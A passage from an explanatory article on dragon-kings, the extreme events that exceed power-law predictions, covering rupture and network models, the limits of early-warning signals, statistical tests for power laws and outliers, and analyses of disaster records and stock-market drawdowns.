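The solution is A = A₀(1 − t/t_c)^(1/(n+1)), where t_c is the moment of rupture. With n = 3, the bar still has 84 per cent of its cross-section halfway through its life, 56 per cent when a tenth of its life remains, and 32 per cent when a hundredth remains. Anyone extrapolating from the first half of its life would expect the bar to last much longer than it does.

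Real quantities never become infinite, because the system fails first. In laboratory tests of materials, the final rupture releases far more energy than any of the small cracks before it, and Sornette counts it as a dragon-king. This is his clearest example, but it differs from markets and faults, which go on to have further events of all sizes. A sample breaks in two only once, and its size largely determines how much energy that break releases.

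### Suppressed small events

If small avalanches keep a system near its critical point by releasing load, a control that stops them will let the load build up, provided that loading continues at the same rate. This follows from the model of Mikaberidze and colleagues, in which weak dissipation produces the hump. Sornette and Ouillon cite a related experiment in which people balanced a stick on a fingertip. The sizes of most corrective movements followed a power law, but the largest movements had a characteristic size and came at the onset of a fall, when the fluctuations had become too large to control.

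Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings*, modelled the choice of what to reinforce in a network of up to a million nodes, each linked to three others. A weak node fails when one neighbour fails, and a strong node fails when two do. Strong nodes slowly decay into weak ones, and a weak node that fails has a small chance of becoming strong when repaired. Most failures stay within one cluster of weak nodes, but a large failing cluster is likely to touch some strong node twice. That node then fails and spreads the failure to the next cluster, and eventually more than 99.9 per cent of the network fails. When the researchers made strong nodes unable to fail, these system-wide collapses disappeared.

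With the same average effort, reinforcing randomly chosen weak nodes led to more frequent system-wide collapses than reinforcing nodes that had failed, probably because repair after failure concentrates on large clusters, where many nodes fail at once. Comparing several clusters and strengthening a node in the largest made collapses rarer by orders of magnitude. Slightly more reinforcement of failed nodes also helped a great deal. The model is therefore a reason to avoid badly placed controls, but not to let small failures happen.

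### Why warnings should appear

Sornette argues that dragon-kings often occur near a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in conditions makes a system's usual state unstable or removes it altogether. Before that happens, the forces that restore the usual state weaken. Bouchaud gives the simplest model, in which x is the distance from equilibrium:

dx/dt = −κx + random shocks

The number κ is the strength of the pull back to equilibrium. After a single shock, x shrinks to 37 per cent of its initial value in time 1/κ. If shocks keep arriving with strength σ, the variance of x is σ²/2κ. As κ falls, the system recovers more slowly, which is called critical slowing down, and the variance grows because the effects of old shocks remain when new ones arrive.

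| κ, per day | Recovery time | Correlation between successive days | Typical fluctuation, relative to κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 0.99 | 10 |

An observer who knows nothing about the cause could in principle detect the danger from rising variance or from a growing correlation between one day and the next. But slow fluctuations provide few independent readings. With a year of daily data, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 23 per cent at κ = 0.1 and 74 per cent at κ = 0.01, so the variance becomes harder to measure as it rises.

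The signal can also come late. In a fold, a common type of tipping point, the system follows dx/dt = r − x². It has a stable state at √r and an unstable one at −√r, and both vanish when r reaches zero. Near the stable state, the recovery rate κ is 2√r. If r falls steadily to zero over 100 months, the recovery time has only doubled when 25 months remain, and it reaches ten times its original value with one month left. The distance between the two states is also 2√r, so by the time the recovery time has doubled, a sudden push half as large as the one needed at the start can tip the system.

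### From mechanism to prediction

Sornette wrote in 2026 that dragon-kings are "in principle, more diagnosable" than the black swan view suggests. But a separate mechanism does not by itself make them easier to diagnose. Sornette and Ouillon acknowledge that if dragon-kings depend only on the size of the system, they may occur at random times. Forecasters could then estimate how often they happen but not when the next one will come.

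Prediction also does not require a separate mechanism for the largest events. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, measure predictability as the reduction in uncertainty compared with a completely random process that has the same average rate. They apply this measure to a standard aftershock model in which every earthquake can trigger others. The model draws all magnitudes independently from one distribution, so it contains no dragon-kings. The timing of its earthquakes is still partly predictable, and more so when the branching number is higher.

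A dragon-king can therefore be foreseen only if its precursors are measurable, distinctive and early enough to use. Nobody may be recording the decisive variable. In the models of *Mechanisms and Pathways of Extreme Events in Partially Observed Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026), the hidden process behind an extreme event had often begun while the observed series still looked normal. Analysis of the whole record, including data from after the event, detected this phase earlier than a method limited to data available at the time. Studies of past disasters also draw on later data, so they can easily make a warning look earlier than it was.

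Distinctive signals are difficult to establish because researchers can choose what to measure, how to filter it and what threshold triggers an alarm. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that such choices can produce signals that are accurate for past tipping points but give false alarms or misses for future ones. Sornette and Ouillon's list of signals includes both increasing and decreasing autocorrelation, so almost any event could appear, in hindsight, to have had a warning. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that warnings sometimes precede harmless transitions, and that changes in external noise can imitate critical slowing down. A system that always stays near its critical point, as in Bak's theory, would always recover slowly, so slow recovery could not signal an approaching catastrophe. Field results are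 mixed at best, and *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal failed to give useful warning of honey bee colony collapse.

Even a genuine precursor may appear too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point in systems with several interacting variables. In the network of Lin and colleagues, the size of the first failed cluster predicted a system-wide collapse very well, but it could be measured only after the failure had begun. The share of weak nodes, which an operator could monitor beforehand, was a poor predictor unless reinforcement was fairly frequent. One collapse can also set off another, and the 2025 study of cascades found cases in which warning signs appeared in the first system but not in the one downstream.

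Even within a single system, some extreme events can be easier to predict than others. *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning* (2026) found that some extreme events in simulated turbulence were predictable much further ahead than others, depending on how long certain groups of vortices persisted beforehand. This supports Sornette's view that organised structures can give warning, but it also means that researchers can't promise to predict extreme events in general.

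An outside shock may arrive before any of these signs appear. Sornette compares a market in a bubble to a ruler standing upright on a finger, which will fall sooner or later, and the puff of air that topples it hardly matters. The comparison suits a system already close to instability, but a large enough shock can also tip a stable one. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes this noise-induced tipping from the loss of stability that produces critical slowing down, and from tipping caused by conditions that change too quickly for the system to follow. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* lists outside shocks among the mechanisms of dragon-kings, although elsewhere it defines dragon-kings as arising from a system's own dynamics. Its example of such a shock is the meteorite that killed the dinosaurs, which nothing in the biosphere could have signalled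 in advance.

### An uneven list of cases

Sornette's examples, which range from ruptured materials to French cities, are not equally convincing. Sornette and Ouillon report that landslides, wildfires and volcanic eruptions show no excess of very large events. They also reject a supposed anomaly in Colorado River floods, where researchers had added two much older floods to a 42-year record. The largest flood in a thousand years will naturally look too large when compared with floods from only four decades. The claims about stock-market drawdowns and nuclear accidents depend on the choice of data and statistical test.

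Earthquakes matter most to the theory because Bak's followers used them as the model of an unpredictable disaster. Some seismologists had long argued that certain faults produce "characteristic" earthquakes, which break the whole fault and recur at a similar size. A forecast based on one such series, at Parkfield in California, gave a 95 per cent window for the next shock, which came in 2004, more than ten years after the window ended. Whether an earthquake looks exceptional also depends on which others it is compared with. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* found that the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China stood out from the power law in most of the windows of space and time it examined, but not in the largest, which covered a radius of 2,000 kilometres and 30 years.

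In *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, Li and Sornette (2025) used an algorithm to group earthquakes by their density on the map, which avoids drawing boundaries by hand. They then tested whether two Chinese earthquakes belonged to the same distribution as the smaller ones that had preceded them. If they did, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed would be between 0.003 and 0.01 for the Haicheng earthquake of 1975, and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the Tangshan earthquake of 1976. Li and Sornette advise caution, especially over Tangshan, because few earlier earthquakes were available for comparison. Sornette and Ouillon concluded in 2012 that there was no irrefutable evidence of dragon-kings among earthquakes, and two tests on so few events do not provide such evidence.

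If the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes were both dragon-kings, that status did not guarantee a forecast. A dense swarm of foreshocks preceded the Haicheng earthquake, and the authorities forecast it and evacuated people in freezing weather. Seventeen months later, the Tangshan earthquake struck without an official warning and killed nearly 240,000 people. Li and Sornette reply that more systematic procedures might have predicted Tangshan as well, but they rely on retrospective analyses. The successful forecast does not establish that Haicheng was a dragon-king, since foreshocks also occur in models where every earthquake follows the same power law.

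## How power laws and outliers are tested

Whether an event is too large for a power law depends on the curve fitted to the data. Before testing for dragon-kings, researchers therefore need a sound way to fit that curve and a way to check that the data follow it at all.

### The trouble with straight lines

The traditional method is to fit a straight line to the data on log-log axes by least squares and take μ from its slope. Researchers usually judge the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Clauset and colleagues point out that a low R² would count against a power law, but that researchers rarely see one, because many other falling curves also lie close to a straight line on these axes. When they drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three samples looked roughly straight.

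An exceedance plot also looks smoother than the data justify. Neighbouring points share most of their events, so their random errors are correlated, but the standard formula for the uncertainty of a slope assumes independent errors. For 10,000 simulated values with a true μ of 1.5, a line through the exceedance plot gave 1.487 with a stated error of 0.0003, about 40 times smaller than the actual error. Lines through histograms gave 0.4 and 0.2. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that such graphical fits can be "grossly erroneous".

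### Estimating the exponent

The better method is maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n events at or above a threshold S₀, the answer is

μ = n / [ln(S₁/S₀) + ln(S₂/S₀) + … + ln(Sₙ/S₀)]

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail exponent μ is one divided by the average of ln(size/threshold) over all events above the threshold. This works because, if the sizes follow a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/μ.

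Suppose five accidents cost $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $150 million, and the threshold is $10 million. The natural logarithms of each loss divided by the threshold are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.71, which add up to 5.38, so μ = 5/5.38 = 0.93. The standard error is about μ/√n, or 0.42 here, so the sample is too small to show whether the mean loss is finite. If the last accident had cost $1.5 billion instead, μ would be 0.65. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least about 50 events for a reliable estimate. With 50 events and μ near 1, the standard error is still 0.14.

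### Choosing the threshold and checking the fit

If the threshold is too low, the fit includes small events that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try many thresholds, fit the exponent μ to the events above each one, and measure the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. In deliberately difficult simulations, they needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to locate it well, far more than most disaster records contain.

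The threshold above which a power law is fitted can vary greatly with the measure of distance between the data and the fitted curve. Filimonov and Sornette (2014), in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, also tried the Anderson–Darling distance, which gives more weight to the extremes. For six of their futures contracts, it set the threshold so high that fewer than 100 events remained.

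Maximum likelihood produces an exponent for any data, even data that do not follow a power law. To check the fit, Clauset and colleagues generate a few thousand artificial records from the fitted curve, fit a new power law to each, and measure the gap between each record and its own curve. The p-value is the share of artificial records with a larger gap than the real one, and they reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less. Fitting pulls the curve towards the data, so without refitting, the artificial gaps would be too large and real data would pass too easily.

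A record may pass the goodness-of-fit test for a power law only because it is short. "Power-law distributions in empirical data" reports simulations in which samples of up to 100 values from lognormal and exponential distributions also passed on average. The test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is insensitive to the largest events because the observed and fitted probabilities of exceeding them are both close to zero. A record could therefore contain a dragon-king, an outlier too large to fit the power law, and still pass.

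The last step compares the power law with rivals such as the lognormal. Clauset and colleagues calculate how probable the data are under the best-fitting power law and under the best-fitting rival, then take the logarithm of the ratio. Its sign shows which fits better, and a second p-value shows whether the difference could be due to chance. Often neither fits significantly better. This matters for disasters because curves that agree over the observed range can give very different frequencies for larger events.

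### Twenty-four data sets

Of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues examined, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law. When they compared the power law with rival distributions, only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby-Dick*, gave it what they called good support. In ten others the power law was plausible but so were its rivals, and in three it had no support. In the remaining ten, a power law with an exponential cut-off, which bends downwards at the largest sizes, fitted better than a pure one. Solar flares belong to this last group despite a p-value of 1.00 on the goodness-of-fit test, so passing that test alone does little to establish a pure power law.

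| Record | Events above threshold | μ | p-value | Verdict on the pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blackouts, 1984–2002, by customers affected | 59 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | Plausible, as are rivals |
| Wars, 1816–1980, by battle deaths relative to population | 70 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.20 | Plausible, as are rivals |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006, by deaths | 547 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 0.68 | Plausible, as are rivals |
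| Wildfires on US federal land, 1986–1996, by area | 521 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | Cut-off fits better |
| Californian earthquakes, 1910–1992, by amplitude | 11,697 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | below 0.01 | Cut-off fits better |

Only 59 of the 211 blackouts on record lay above the threshold of 230,000 customers. The lognormal fitted these slightly better than the power law, but not significantly so, and the data could not firmly rule out even an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. Earthquakes, the standard example of a power law in nature, failed the power-law test with nearly 12,000 events above their threshold. A record that long exposes small departures from a power law that would go unnoticed among 59 blackouts, so the blackouts may have passed partly for lack of data.

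### Testing for dragon-kings

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, proposed the "DK-test", which ranks the logarithms of event sizes from the largest down and compares the gaps between them. In a power law with exponent μ, the gap between the largest and second-largest averages 1/μ, the next gap averages half as much, the next a third as much, and so on. Multiplying each gap by its rank therefore gives them all the same average. The test divides the average of the top r rescaled gaps by the average of the others, where r is the number of suspected outliers. The exponent cancels out, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Under a power law, the ratio follows an F-distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom, where n is the number of events. Pisarenko and Sornette take a p-value below 0.1 as evidence of a dragon-king.

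In the sample of five accidents, the top gap is ln(150/40) = 1.32 and the other four rescaled gaps average 1.01. The ratio is 1.30 and the p-value is 0.32, so the $150 million loss is not exceptional. Changing the two largest losses, and leaving the other three at $12 million, $15 million and $20 million, gives quite different results:

| Two largest losses | p-value with one suspect | p-value with two suspects |
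|---|---|---|
| $40 million and $150 million | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| $40 million and $1.5 billion | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The $1.5 billion accident in the second row counts as a dragon-king only if the analyst tests it by itself. In the third row, a test for a single outlier misses two obvious ones because they are so close in size, an error statisticians call masking. The opposite error, swamping, occurs when a test labels an ordinary event an outlier because the analyst grouped it with a huge one.

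Pisarenko and Sornette's second test, the "U-test", estimates μ without the suspected dragon-kings, then calculates the chance that an event of each rank would be at least as large as the one observed. They applied both tests to city populations. For Russia, the DK-test identified Moscow and St Petersburg as dragon-kings, while the U-test identified none. London as a city qualified on both tests, though barely on the U-test, but its whole built-up area qualified on neither. Paris qualified only as a built-up area, and only on the DK-test.

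The choice of comparison group can change whether a test finds an outlier. Pisarenko and Sornette found that New York was not exceptional among the 39 largest American urban areas. After looking at the plot, they narrowed the group to the 14 largest and treated three as suspected outliers. The exponent for the remaining 11 was 2.8 instead of 1.3, and the DK-test classified New York, Los Angeles and Chicago as dragon-kings. They concluded that an analyst should call an event a dragon-king relative to a stated number of smaller ones. That is sensible, but the p-value does not account for choosing the group by eye, so false alarms are more likely than it suggests.

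### Several outliers at once

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) compares ways of finding several outliers without fixing their number beforehand. An inward test starts with the largest event, removes it if it is an outlier, and moves on to the next. An outward test starts with the smallest suspected outlier, setting the larger ones aside, and works up to the largest. The outward test avoids masking, in which some outliers hide others, but each step needs a stricter significance level to limit the overall rate of false alarms. Wheatley and Sornette reduced masking in the inward test by comparing each suspect only with events too small to be outliers themselves.

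Another method is a mixture model, which assumes that most events follow the power law while a few belong to a separate hump at the top, and gives each event a probability of belonging to the hump. On simulated records of 50 events, the best method depended on the pattern of outliers. An inward test detected a single outlier in 64 per cent of records, against 30 per cent for an outward test and 9 per cent for the mixture model. With five outliers of similar size, the inward test succeeded in only 4 per cent of records, the outward test in 91 per cent and the mixture model in 95 per cent. An analyst must therefore guess how the outliers are arranged before choosing a test, and trying every method until one succeeds would increase the rate of false alarms.

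All these tests also depend on the assumed curve. Wheatley and Sornette simulated records of 30 events with no outliers, but with a tail slightly heavier than the tests assumed. Tests designed for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate had rates of 30 to 50 per cent, and a check of the assumed curve would have missed the error in about half of the records. They recommend concentrating on the tail because, by a theorem of extreme value theory, the part of almost any well-behaved distribution above a high enough threshold is close to either an exponential or a power law, unless the distribution has an upper limit. They also recommend repeating the test at many thresholds and accepting an outlier only if it persists over a run of consecutive thresholds, with roughly one threshold for every ten events in the sample.

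Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings*, fitted a power law to the largest 10 per cent of events, leaving out the top 1 per cent, and calculated a range in which each of the top points should fall 95 per cent of the time. Fitting a different set of events could reverse the result. In samples of 1,000 values from a stretched exponential distribution, which has a lighter tail than a power law, the fourth-largest value fell outside its range in 6 per cent of samples with the original fit, but in 78 per cent when they fitted the top 25 per cent without the top 2.5 per cent.

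Janczura and Weron's main example of real disasters was a record of American catastrophe insurance losses. An earlier study of losses in the 1990s had fitted one curve to the whole record, and Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake appeared to be outliers. Janczura and Weron extended the record to 2004 and fitted only the tail, obtaining a tail exponent of μ = 0.97. Under this fit, neither event was an outlier, and neither were the attacks of 11 September 2001. Apparent outliers among stock-market drawdowns disappeared in a similar way, and they described dragon-kings as "a model dependent feature".

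### Problems with disaster records

Small accidents often go unreported, which flattens the curve at its lower end. Suppose the true μ is 1.2 and half the events within a factor of two of the threshold are missing. The maximum-likelihood formula then gives about 0.96, however long the record, which implies an infinite mean loss when the true mean is finite. A flatter fitted curve also makes the largest events seem less exceptional, so under-reporting can hide a dragon-king. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold, and *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) excluded nuclear accidents costing less than $20 million for this reason.

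A long record may also mix periods with different technology. Wheatley and Sornette fitted a power law with μ = 1.05 to the 168 epidemics since 1960 that killed at least 300 people, and compared it with the 14 epidemics since 1900 that killed more than 10,000, all but one of them before 1960. They classed even the smallest of the 14, a cholera outbreak that killed 10,276 people in Egypt in 1947, as an outlier with a p-value of 0.002. That p-value is hard to explain, because their own curve implies that about four in 168 such epidemics should kill more than 10,000. Large epidemics were indeed concentrated before 1960, but Wheatley and Sornette attribute this to later sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics, so it is only weak evidence of a special mechanism for large epidemics.

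Physical limits cause a different problem, because a power law has no largest event. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed 565 conflicts over 2,000 years and found μ of about 0.67, and so an apparently infinite mean. To take account of the limit, they transformed each death toll Y into

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

where H is the upper limit, the world population of 7.2 billion, and L is the lower threshold. Small values hardly change, so 70 million deaths become about 70.3 million. Values near the limit stretch without bound, so 3.6 billion become about 5 billion and 7.1 billion become about 31 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fitted an unbounded heavy tail to Z and converted the result back into a finite mean for Y.

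With death tolls rescaled to today's population, their main estimate was an average of 37 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about twice the average for the recorded conflicts. Raising the upper limit on deaths to 9 billion increased the estimate only to 40 million. But the method assumes that the same tail continues almost to human extinction, whereas no recorded conflict killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population. For a factory or reactor, the limit itself would be uncertain.

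The losses are estimates. Historians put the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at anything from 8 million to 36 million. The ranking of wars also depends on whether deaths are counted in absolute numbers or relative to world population. The Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million, but the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period were about six times deadlier relative to world population. Historians also group many separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, so some very large events in the data may not have been single events.

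The estimated exponent is fairly robust to errors in individual losses, because it is calculated from the logarithms of the losses. With 50 events and μ = 1, doubling one loss changes the estimate by about 1.4 per cent. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a check in which Cirillo and Taleb drew 100,000 sets of death tolls for conflicts from between the low and high estimates, and the exponent hardly changed. When they removed up to a tenth of the conflicts at random, the apparent mean remained infinite in more than 99 per cent of trials.

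A test of whether the single largest event is an outlier is sensitive to error in that event's estimated size. In a long record with a tail exponent μ of 1, the p-value is roughly the second-largest loss divided by the largest. Halving the estimated cost of the largest disaster therefore doubles the p-value. If it rises from 0.08 to 0.16, the disaster no longer counts as a dragon-king (an event too large to fit the power law) at the 0.1 significance level.

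## Records of financial losses

Financial records are much better than those of wars or epidemics. Daily prices go back more than a century, and for recent decades researchers can examine every trade. Great crashes, however, are as rare in these records as other great disasters are in their own records.

### The tail of price changes

The return on an asset is the percentage change in its price over a fixed interval, such as a day. In 1963 Mandelbrot studied cotton prices and found far more large returns than a bell curve predicts. He proposed a Lévy-stable law, a heavy-tailed distribution with μ below 2 that keeps its shape when daily returns add up to monthly ones. He estimated μ at about 1.7 for cotton, which implies an infinite variance. Bouchaud notes that very large returns are rarer than a stable law implies.

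In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues measured the tail from every trade on the three main American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They found μ of about 3, and checked the result on intervals of up to two hours and on 13 years of the S&P 500 index. With μ = 3, a return ten times larger is 1,000 times rarer, compared with 50 times rarer for Mandelbrot's cotton prices. The variance is finite, so a market's volatility, the typical size of its returns, is well defined. But the average fourth power of the returns is infinite, so estimates of volatility converge slowly.

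Later studies found similar tails elsewhere, though not always the same exponent. *The Power (Law) of Indian Markets* reports μ close to 3 in India, contrary to earlier suggestions that emerging markets have thinner tails. Bouchaud gives a range of 3 to 5 for almost all traded assets, including cryptocurrencies. Filimonov and Sornette estimated exponents between 3.5 and 5.9 for negative 30-second returns on 20 stock-index futures (contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date). They had divided each return by the previous day's volatility, which thins the tail because it shrinks large moves that follow a volatile day. The exponent of 3 is therefore a rough regularity, but all these estimates are well above Mandelbrot's.

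### Crashes as drawdowns

A crash can last several days, but daily returns record it as separate losses. On four successive trading days in October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 3.8, 2.4, 4.6 and 22.6 per cent, so an investor who held throughout lost 30.7 per cent. Together, these consecutive falls count as one drawdown. Of the Dow's 14 largest drawdowns in the twentieth century, nine lasted four days or more.

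Drawdowns can also reveal dependence between days that ordinary correlation misses. Johansen and Sornette give an artificial example in *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*. A coin toss is worth +1 or −1 each day, and the price changes by today's toss plus the product of the previous two. Successive changes are uncorrelated, yet the price never falls more than two days in a row.

To show that the four daily losses of October 1987 were linked, Johansen and Sornette assumed that daily losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.63 per cent. If the four losses were independent, their combined probability would then be about 10⁻²³. Most of this improbability comes from the assumed distribution, which gives the last day's loss of 22.6 per cent a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ on its own. According to *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000*, the Dow loses 5 per cent in a day about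 once every two years. If larger losses follow the inverse cubic law, a loss of 22.6 per cent should occur about once in 185 years. Johansen and Sornette accept that most of the largest one-day falls are not outliers, and base their case on runs of losses.

### The great crashes and the fitted curve

Johansen and Sornette, in *Stock market crashes are outliers*, first made that case for the Dow between 1900 and 1994. Drawdowns of less than about 15 per cent followed an exponential curve, but the crashes of 1914, 1929 and 1987 lay far above it. They later extended the analysis to 12 stock indices, three exchange rates, gold and 29 large American companies, using a stretched exponential:

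N(x) = A exp[−(x/χ)^z]

Here N(x) is the number of drawdowns of at least x, A is the total number, χ sets the typical size, and z sets the shape. A value of z below 1 gives a heavier tail than an exponential. The curve fitted about 98 per cent of drawdowns, but the largest were more frequent than the curve would give. Paris was the only stock index without such outliers, although Tokyo was borderline. Among the companies, only America Online and JDS Uniphase lacked them. Runs of gains produced outliers in only about half of the series.

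*Characterization of large price variations in financial markets* gives the curve for the Dow from 1900 to May 2000, with 6,469 drawdowns, z = 0.83 and χ of about 1.3 per cent. The curve implies 30 falls of 10 per cent or more, and 0.11 falls as large as the 23.6 per cent fall of 1929. Three falls of that size occurred, about 26 times the expected number, which is within the range of 10 to 100 times that *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* gives for extreme drawdowns.

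The excess depends heavily on the curve chosen for comparison. Johansen and Sornette prove in an appendix that, if daily returns are independent and have a power-law tail, drawdowns have a tail with the same exponent. Returns have μ near 3, so a power law is a natural alternative. The table compares the two curves, with the power law starting from the same 30 falls of 10 per cent or more.

| Falls in the Dow at least as large as | Observed | Stretched exponential | Power law with μ = 3 |
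|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 (18.6 per cent) | 4 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 1929 (23.6 per cent) | 3 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 1987 (30.7 per cent) | 1 | 0.008 | 1.0 |

The great crashes are about as frequent as a power law predicts. Even with μ = 4.5, it predicts 0.6 falls as large as that of 1929 and 0.2 as large as that of 1987, far more than the stretched exponential does. The 1914 crash, one of the three, is also doubtful. The New York exchange was closed from the end of July to December that year, and most of the recorded loss probably comes from the reopening, when the index appears to plunge because its publishers later recalculated it with a different set of stocks.

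Johansen and Sornette concede that nobody can prove absolutely that outliers exist, so they added a test that needs no fitted curve. They shuffled each series of daily returns 1,000 times and counted the large drawdowns that appeared. For indices, currencies and gold, the real series had more large drawdowns than the shuffled ones, at about 99 per cent confidence. The results for companies were weaker, with only six of 25 above 98 per cent confidence.

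The shuffling test shows that the order of returns matters, but not that crashes have a special mechanism. Large price changes tend to follow other large changes, whether up or down. Shuffling destroys this pattern, which Mandelbrot had already noticed and which is called volatility clustering. Clustering makes long losing runs deeper even if each day's direction is random. To allow for this, Johansen and Sornette simulated about a million years of trading with a GARCH model, in which a large move raises the expected size of later ones. No simulated century contained three crashes like the Dow's. That result counts against this particular model of clustering, but it depends on the 1914 figure being sound.

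Janczura and Weron repeated the analysis for the Nasdaq index, using 7,661 daily closing values from 1971 to 2000. They found 1,543 drawdowns, slightly more than the 1,495 in the original study. A stretched exponential fitted to all of them reproduced the earlier curve almost exactly, but nearly all of the largest 10 per cent of drawdowns deviated from it. They concluded that the curve was wrong, because it would make about 150 drawdowns exceptional. When they fitted the same type of curve only to the largest 10 per cent, leaving out the top 1 per cent, even the most extreme drawdowns were not outliers.

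Janczura and Weron's result undermines the claim that the Nasdaq's largest drawdowns form a class of their own, but they did not test the other indices, and the Dow and the S&P 500 broke from the curve more sharply. Their fit also used some of the drawdowns that Johansen and Sornette regarded as exceptional, which makes outliers harder to find. Still, the claim should hold under a reasonable change of curve, and for the Nasdaq it did not.

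### Falls within a trading day

Filimonov and Sornette partly answered this objection in their study of futures by comparing drawdowns with a power law fitted to the tail. They identified about 2.4 million drawdowns in 20 markets, using prices at 30-second intervals from 2005 to 2011. Half of the drawdowns in a typical market lasted no more than two minutes.

Filimonov and Sornette also changed the definition of a drawdown. Under the older definition, a one-day rise of 0.01 per cent midway through a 40 per cent fall splits it into two falls of about 20 per cent. They ignored rebounds smaller than the previous day's typical 30-second price move, and expressed the size of each drawdown as a multiple of that move. The definition also affects results in daily data. Johansen and Sornette found that the German invasion of France and the Low Countries in 1940 caused a fall in the Dow of either 11.4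 per cent over two days or 23.7 per cent over 44 days, depending on the tolerance for rebounds.

The power laws for intraday drawdowns mostly had exponents between 4 and 5. More than half of the drawdowns in the tail contained no exceptional 30-second return, so an unusual run of moderate losses was enough to make them large. When Filimonov and Sornette shuffled the returns within each day, the heavy tail largely disappeared. Shuffling within each day preserves differences in volatility between days but still removes clustering within the day.

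They then applied a stricter version of the DK-test to the 200 largest drawdowns in each market and found dragon-kings in seven of the 20. At their significance level of 0.1, about two markets would show an outlier by chance. The 11 dragon-kings in the seven markets occurred on only three days.

| Date | Markets with dragon-kings | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2005 | France, Germany, Britain, Spain | 6 | Bombings in London |
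| 6 May 2010 | Three American indices | 3 | "Flash crash", with no external news |
| 27 December 2010 | France, Germany | 2 | Sudden fall at the opening, with no external news |

Because these markets react to one another, the evidence amounts to three episodes in seven years. The bombings account for six of the 11 drawdowns, and no one could have predicted them from earlier prices. The statistical test therefore identifies unusually large falls whatever their cause, including some that do not fit Sornette's idea of a dragon-king as the product of a system's own dynamics.

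The tests gave conflicting results even when the markets were pooled. The older DK-test labelled as many as 400 drawdowns outliers, while the stricter one found none. Filimonov and Sornette called these results "contradictory and confusing" and blamed the tests' lack of power. The U-test found 23 outliers, but its result depends on the estimated exponent, so it is open to the same kind of objection that Janczura and Weron raised.

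### News and feedback

In the studies that Bouchaud cites, most large price jumps had no obvious cause on news feeds such as Bloomberg. Some economists reply that the news may have been private. Bouchaud answers that informed traders have good reason to trade quietly, because they lose their advantage as soon as they make the price jump. This is a good reply to the idea that a single well-informed trader caused the jump, but a missing headline is still weak evidence that nothing happened, because a rumour or a forced sale by a fund may never reach a news feed.

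The speed at which volatility recovers after a shock gives evidence of the shock's origin that does not depend on news archives. Johansen and Sornette cite a 2002 analysis in which volatility returned to normal quickly after outside shocks but more slowly after shocks that had built up within the market. The analysis classed most volatility shocks as internal.

Another approach estimates how much trading is triggered by earlier trading. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. The feedback parameter, g, is a branching number and the share of all events that earlier events triggered. Estimates for markets are usually 0.8 or more, which would mean that earlier activity triggered at least four-fifths of all activity. Filimonov and Sornette report that g reached its critical value of 1 shortly before and during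 the flash crash of 2010.

These estimates probably include some activity that is not a reaction. Large investors split their orders, so a cluster of trades may carry out one decision made hours earlier. A model that assumes a steady background rate will also classify the extra trading on a busy morning as feedback. High values of g show that market activity is strongly clustered, but not necessarily that traders are responding to one another.

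### Sorting crashes by origin

In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, Johansen and Sornette identified 49 outliers in stock, bond, currency and gold markets and examined the prices before each one. If prices had grown faster than exponentially with quickening oscillations, as in the LPPLS formula, they called the crash endogenous. If not, they looked for a historical event that could have caused it. They classed 25 outliers as endogenous and 22 as exogenous, and attributed the other two to Japan's long decline after 1989. Of the 31 outliers in stock indices, 19 were endogenous. The endogenous crashes include those of 1929 and 1987 on Wall Street, and the exogenous ones include the market falls that followed the outbreak of war in 1914 and President Nixon's resignation in 1974.

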